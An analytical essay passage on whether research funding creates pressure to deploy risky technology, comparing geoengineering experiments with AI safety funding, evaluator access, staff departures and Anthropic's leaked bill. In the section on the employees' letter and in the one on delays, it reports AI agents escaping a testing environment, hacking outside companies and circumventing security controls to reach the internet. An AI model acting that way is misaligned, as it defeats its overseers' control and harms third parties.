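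In terms of the earlier formula, cancelling an experiment can lower both the chance of later deployment and the chance of detecting a fault. Which effect matters more depends on the experiment. SPICE would mainly have tested delivery equipment, so we probably lost little knowledge about danger when it was cancelled. SCoPEx was partly a study of how particles behave in the stratosphere, so even someone who hopes the technology is never used has more reason to regret its cancellation.

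Campaigns that embarrass universities into stopping projects also have less influence over private firms, which answer to investors. Stardust said in a 2023 presentation that it had already tried "test particles" outdoors at low altitude, in trials it had not made public. In SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the company describes these as equipment checks with commercially available materials, such as the white smoke that aircraft use at air shows. It has also planned a test in which a jet would draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it on board, without releasing them.

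### How the proposed safeguards would work

In their 2013 article *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jane Long and Dane Scott set out a plan for keeping personal interests from distorting the research. They named four dangers: fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism. For example, they argued that fear may lead scientists to hide a bad result to avoid losing face and institutions to exaggerate benefits to avoid losing money. They used fanaticism to mean rigid ideology, among opponents as well as supporters.

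An institute that studies only geoengineering has a reason to want it accepted, because it may have to close otherwise. Long and Scott's main remedy was to give the research to bodies responsible for a wide range of climate measures, including emissions cuts and adaptation. Such a body could reject aerosols and move its staff to other work, as a drug company can when a compound fails. They also wanted funders and universities to publicise and reward research showing that a method is useless or dangerous, so that a scientist's career would not depend on favourable results.

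Another idea comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories, where secrecy made ordinary peer review impossible. One team develops a design and a second team tries to find everything wrong with it. The second team earns its reputation by finding faults, so nobody has to be impartial, but it needs full access to the work. Keith and Visioni did not have that access when they publicly disputed Stardust's claims in 2025, because the company had not yet disclosed what its particle was made of.

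Public funding is supposed to make elected politicians answerable for the decision to do research. Long and Scott also opposed patents on publicly funded work, because a patent is worth most to its owner if people use the invention. Neither measure stops a private company from raising its own money and filing its own patents, as Stardust has done.

A *stage gate* is a point at which a project must wait until outside reviewers approve its next step. Callies recommended approvals of this kind, which directly address the problem of incremental development. A gate works only if reviewers can consider where the whole series of steps is leading. If they can consider only whether the next balloon flight is safe, they will probably approve it, because a single flight is nearly always safe.

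Long and Scott also wanted independent advisory boards, and thought one might have advised the government to cancel SPICE before the project's own scientists did. The advisory committee for SCoPEx later came close to filling this role. This case is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can halt an experiment, though the committee acted under outside pressure and in response to a lack of consultation, not a dangerous result.

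### The safeguards in practice

ARIA's £56.8 million programme is the largest test of public funding so far. Sanborn and Sapinski found that its 22 grants divide as follows.

| Type of project | Grants | Value (millions of 2024 dollars) | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor experiments | 5 | 30.6 | 54% |
| Outdoor monitoring | 4 | 11.2 | 20% |
| Laboratory experiments | 1 | 6.1 | 11% |
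| Computer modelling | 7 | 4.9 | 9% |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | 3.5 | 6% |

The programme meets several of Long and Scott's conditions. The money is public, ARIA publishes the value of its grants, and the agency supports unrelated fields, so it would continue even if every cooling method failed. Only one of the five outdoor projects concerns stratospheric aerosols. For that project, scientists at Cambridge plan to send samples of natural materials up on balloons for hours or weeks, then recover the samples to see how they have changed.

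ARIA falls short in other respects. Companies received about $10.6 million of the money, so public funding has not kept commercial interests out. ARIA also calls the subject "climate cooling", and Sanborn and Sapinski object that this describes the result its supporters hope for instead of what the technology does. How the agency responds if a project goes badly matters more than the name, but the grants are too recent to show whether it will publicise a discouraging result or refuse to fund the next stage.

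Private funders make it harder for outsiders to run such tests. Sanborn and Sapinski cite a warning from Talati and two colleagues that when a foundation stops funding a line of work without explanation, nobody can tell whether the idea failed or the funder disliked the answer. Talati's alliance is now working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American Geophysical Union and other groups on common standards for research. These would be voluntary, so a company that ignored them would mainly risk damage to its reputation.

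The nonprofit Reflective's research plan allows for the possibility of rejection. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026), published by Reflective's head in September 2026, lists 45 research activities, working backward from a decision on whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosols responsibly or should rule them out. This is better than funding one interesting paper after another, because it directs money toward results that could change the decision. But Reflective is the kind of specialised organisation that Long and Scott warned about, and a firm "no" would remove much of its reason to exist. The plan would be more convincing if an unrelated body were asked to decide what counts as a "no" before the results arrive.

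Even a well-run programme can only produce findings, and governments would still have to act on them. ARIA paid for two studies of how negotiations over deployment might go, led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to count for more than the climate in the simulated negotiations, and that participants often overlooked scientific experts. Simulations are a rough guide to real negotiations, but these results are a warning that governments may not act on research findings, and they were reported by an agency with every reason to hope that governments will listen to its scientists.

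## Observing a live case: AI safety research funding

Stardust has yet to find a government that will buy its particles, but AI companies already have paying customers, and in 2026 they were releasing stronger models every few months. AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, has developed alongside this business and partly within it. The research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it).

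The most relevant companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both warn that AI could become extremely dangerous and employ people to study the danger, while competing to build the most capable systems. Some critics suspect that the safety work helps the companies build those systems.

### Deployment, more research or restraint

Funding for AI safety research might create a constituency for deploying AI, for more safety research whatever happens, or for restraint. People often treat these claims as one, although evidence for one can count against another.

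The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a good case that research programmes create pressure to deploy what they study. He criticises the strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company builds advanced AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, and that competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, as he believes, spreading them isn't worth the extra racing. On this view, people who joined a company to make AI safer come to need a leading product, because their influence depends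 on it.

Another of Amodei's arguments supports the claim about more research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wants to slow down so that researchers can use them. This is a reasonable scientific point, but it resembles Roger Batzel's argument that weapons experts needed test explosions to stay competent. If each generation of models has faults that researchers could not have found in the previous one, safety researchers will always have a reason to want the next.

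People who want a much longer slowdown also want more safety research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the world needs many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to gain that time. Since both sides want safety research to continue, we can learn little from its popularity among safety researchers. A better test would be whether they ever recommend closing a line of work that has failed.

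The case for restraint begins with the sincerity of AI companies' warnings about extinction. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He is answering cynics who say that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from everyday harms, or win rules that shut out competitors. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

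This is strong evidence that company money did not cause the worry, but weaker evidence against momentum, which can build even when everyone involved is sincere. Edward Teller, for example, sincerely believed that a nuclear test ban would harm his country.

### Who pays for safety research

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later funded the early work on mirror life, promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The grant was partly a way to gain influence over an organization that Open Philanthropy expected to be important.

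The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties meant that the people best able to judge the grant were friends, advisers or relatives of the people receiving it. This does not show that the grant was a mistake, since hardly anyone else was working on AI safety.

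The grant was small compared with Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI of $1 billion, more than thirty times as much. OpenAI would probably have found other money without the grant, so the board seat and the endorsement may have mattered more than the cash.

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led the company's first large investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, also invested (*Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems*, 2021). Tallinn was already a major donor to AI safety charities, and Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main funder. So two of the most important donors to safety research now owned shares in a company that would grow by selling AI.

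The founders' donations may strengthen this link. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to the company's filing to go public (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, October 2026). If some of that money goes to AI safety, as seems likely, the recipients' budgets will depend on the share price. If a founder held shares worth $10 billion, for example, charities would expect $8 billion. If the company then stopped developing new models and its shares fell by 30 per cent, the charities would receive $2.4 billion less. An organisation hoping for part of that money could therefore expect less funding if the company took its advice to stop.

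The pledges also reduce the founders' private interest in a high share price, because each would keep only a fifth of any gain. But the arrangement lets them give the shares away and keep their voting control. A charity could protect its independence by selling donated shares quickly, or by accepting only a fixed sum of money.

Companies employ many of the researchers directly. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The whole field was much smaller than Livermore alone in 1983, though it may have grown quickly since his estimate. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and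 related work, a number equal to about a sixth of McAleese's technical total.

Governments also fund some of the work. Britain founded an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and it relies largely on companies for early access to them. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist founded in 2025 to build safe and trustworthy AI. LawZero's staff do not depend on the success of Anthropic or OpenAI, but they have an interest in governments believing that a safer design is possible.

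University researchers may depend on companies less than critics suppose. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. The share that listed an industry funder rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures cover AI research in general and leave out work that companies publish themselves. Ties to industry looked closer in the part of the field nearest to safety. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cited found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

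Funding can also influence which questions researchers ask. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reports that researchers in private companies concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on the social and ethical implications of AI. It raises the concern that the field could become locked in to one flawed design. If most safety research goes into repairing the kind of system that companies already sell, it may reinforce that lock-in even when nobody is pressing for deployment.

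### What outside evaluators may publish

A safety researcher inside a company can find a fault, but the company decides whether to make it public. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could examine how the company trains its models, report incidents and check whether it kept its commitments.

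Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out the terms. Both announcements mention METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
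| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each group publishes independently |
| What the company can still do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic has also given SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

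These terms are better than those Ray Kidder had in 1982, when the University of California refused to let its own committee study whether the weapons stockpile needed tests, and better than the kind of nondisclosure agreement Stardust once required. But a company can still define "confidential" broadly, and a delay of a few weeks may let it release a model before the criticism appears. Both companies also offered the access voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Evaluators can only publish their findings, not stop a release.

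### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, including those of Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200.

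More than a thousand people whose jobs and shares depend on AI asked for a way to slow its development, which a simple theory of research constituencies would not predict. The weapons laboratories produced no similar appeal. Hugh DeWitt dissented while employed at Livermore, but Norris Bradbury and Carson Mark wrote to President Carter after they had retired from their leadership positions.

However, the signers asked only for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. OpenAI itself supported the letter, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement referred to a need that might arise "at some point in the future". An OpenAI employee therefore took little risk by signing.

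Self-interest could also explain the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how every company might gain if all of them slowed down, but one that slowed alone would fall behind. Asking the government to restrain everyone solves that problem. A general slowdown would also help a company that is currently ahead keep its lead.

Fear is another plausible motive, and it has little to do with safety research funding. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. The signers included senior executives as well as researchers, so the letter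 cannot show that safety staff wanted restraint more than their colleagues did.

### Leaving and staying

Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic soon afterwards, warning that AI could cause human extinction. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agreed with Coxon that AI companies were on course to impose unprecedented risks on society, and argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Digital Market Reports reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture broken.

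Benton's new job shows that he did not have to abandon his profession to criticise his employer, whereas the biologist William Pruitt nearly had to when he lost his post in Alaska. Charities, governments and independent evaluators now employ people with Benton's skills, so safety funding outside the companies makes it easier for company employees to speak out or leave. Benton also remained a safety researcher, which fits two claims equally well: that the field creates a constituency for more safety research, and the claim about restraint.

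Those who stayed were not necessarily less worried. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged that current models pose little risk. Someone with that view might stay because the work seems most useful where the models are. Salary, shares and respected colleagues are also reasons to stay. An outsider cannot tell which reason matters most, and the person concerned may not be able to either.

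In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning". The release of ChatGPT made the conflict too hard for him to ignore. This is rare first-hand testimony for the mechanism Jamieson proposed, but it concerns Bengio's research on making AI more capable, not safety research.

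If the most cautious people follow Bengio's advice and leave a company, it may find fewer faults in its models, and nobody senior may insist on acting on the faults it does find. He would presumably reply that their presence reassures the public while changing little. Bengio has his own interest in the matter, because LawZero needs skilled staff and benefits if people believe the big companies cannot make AI safe, but he could still be right about motivated reasoning.

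We also do not know how many safety researchers considered resigning and decided against it. A few well-publicised departures show that dissent is possible, but not how common it is. The people who leave are likely to be those who were most alarmed or were best able to go.

### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No security or safety incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

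Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be a substantial sacrifice for a competitor, but it does much less to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so when the training run begins it can use better methods than it would have had in November.

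Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that keeping to the rule throughout the period in which AI increasingly improves itself would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would delay the first by roughly two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland's group favours a full pause, but it welcomed Anthropic's commitment and had no obvious reason to understate its effect.

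Readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested less flattering explanations. One asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by delaying, and that Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to protect its weights from theft. Outsiders cannot tell from an essay which explanation is right, but METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to. In September, Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the main way to verify such promises.

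Two less famous decisions are better evidence about deployment. Anthropic found that its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models, so it paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters improved. It also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. By Amodei's account in Johnson's article, the company's own safety work led it in both cases to hold back something it could have used or sold.

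In September OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These companies therefore did respond to safety findings to some degree in 2026. But each finding led to a postponement, and the companies themselves would decide when to resume. A problem that can be fixed in six weeks tests a company much less than one that would require it to abandon a model for good. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that commitment has not yet been tested.

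### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest conflict between a company's interests and its stated concern for safety arose over legislation. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

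Evaluators would have checked the companies' models and reported any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would have required a federal judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer,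 but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

Hashim thought the bill showed business interests defeating safety concerns. That is the natural reading, but it is evidence about companies more than about safety research, because any firm in Anthropic's position would want predictable rules and a high bar for government interference. He also saw the bill as the work of a company that feared arbitrary enforcement after the executive branch had singled it out. Someone sincerely worried about AI could share that fear, since an official with the power to block a dangerous model could use that power to punish a disobedient company.

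Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a more modest explanation in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put some proposals the company had been making for months into legal language and left out newer ideas it was still working on. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing legislators what it would accept.

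Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay took a stronger position. He now wanted mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licensed. Under his proposal, the government could block the release or training of a dangerous model through an administrative process, and states would remain free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The criticism probably contributed to this change, though the midterm elections had also made strict regulation more likely in the meantime.

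The people who objected most effectively were AI safety advocates, many of them at small organisations outside the companies. They could read a legal draft within days and explain what was wrong with it. Anthropic employees had written the bill, and these advocates, whose jobs did not depend on the company, found it unacceptable. Their opposition is some of the best evidence that safety work can produce a constituency for restraint.

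### How far the weapons laboratories are a guide

As with nuclear weapons, most of the people who understand AI well enough to judge whether it is safe work for the organisations that build it. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore could therefore make claims to Carter that only their own staff could check. Amodei can similarly tell Congress that his company's safeguards need six more weeks, and few legislators could contradict him. To address this problem in 1993, Hazel O'Leary brought in independent experts with access to the facts, and embedded evaluators may eventually do the same for AI.

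The differences matter at least as much. A test ban would have ended the laboratories' central activity, but the government was their only customer, so in 1993 it could buy their acceptance by funding other research. No government could make a comparable offer to Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company that gave up selling advanced AI would lose its customers and most of its value. Its safety researchers might be content with a well-funded institute, but they do not control the company.

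This suggests that safety funding adds little to the pressure to deploy. Without safety grants, AI companies would still have customers and investors, and businesses would still want AI that could write software. In the earlier formula, deployment was already likely without the research. Safety work may mainly affect whether anyone finds a serious fault and whether the company acts on it. If nobody had been testing misuse filters, for example, they would not have delayed a release.

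### What safety work gave the companies

The best reply is that this argument assumes the companies would have existed anyway, when safety work helped to create them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money and a respectable board member when it was young, and people who had worked on safety there went on to found Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors. Amodei writes that he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

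Safety research also improved the product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained software on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, so that it could learn goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to make its language models follow instructions, and it became an important part of ChatGPT. A method meant to make AI safer thus made it much easier to sell. A system that does what people ask is also safer in one respect, so this isn't necessarily a reason for regret.

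The reply is strongest on talent. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many came because of some responsible practice. Some of them would presumably have refused to work for a company that ignored the dangers. Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded company also gave it standing in Washington, which is why the leaked bill left it on the defensive, as Gold (2026) put it in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

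How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company faster, more careful, or both. Google was already doing advanced AI research and had plenty of money. Safety work plausibly changed which companies lead and how they behave, and brought powerful AI forward by months, but companies would probably be selling it even if that work had never been done.

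Even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefits, though. A commenter defending Anthropic on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things would have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic quickly built the most powerful AI, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival did. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. But if its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, the world would have been safer without it.

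Nobody can measure that last quantity, and Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree mainly about its size. Amodei writes in a footnote to his essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This gives the critics some support, because if he is right, Anthropic could give up part of its lead, and some of the pressure it puts on its rivals, without losing all of its influence over how they behave.
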